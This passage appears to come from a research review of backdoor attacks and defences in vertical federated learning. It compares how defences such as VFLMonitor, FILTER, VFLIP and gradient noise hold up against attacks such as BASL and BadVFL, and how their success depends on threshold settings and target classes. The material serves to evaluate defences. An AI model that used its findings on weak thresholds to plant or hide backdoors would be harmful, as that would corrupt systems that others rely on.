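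Several defences are also sensitive to their settings. VFLMonitor examines the $k$ most likely labels for each party, and the choice of $k$ strongly affects both missed attacks and false alarms. FILTER similarly depends on a distance threshold, below which it treats two embeddings as almost identical. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that BASL succeeded 94.9 percent of the time with a threshold of 0 and 0.2 percent with a threshold of 0.001. But raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 increased BadVFL's success from 24.4 to 52.2 percent. A defender who does not know which attack to expect cannot tune the setting for that attack.

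Protection can also differ between target classes. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced attack success to below 10 percent for three of the four classes but increased it for the largest class. An average over the four would hide that increase.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence preserved accuracy, stopped attacks and restored correct predictions at the same time. On NUSWIDE, adding noise to the gradients came closer to doing all three than this conclusion suggests. This general defence, which was not designed for vertical systems, reduced attack success from 82.8 to 54.4 percent, and a useless trigger would score 50. Recovery rose from 49.4 to 71.6, close to the main-task score of 75.9. On PTB-XL, however, the same defence reduced the main-task score from 41.9 to 14.2.
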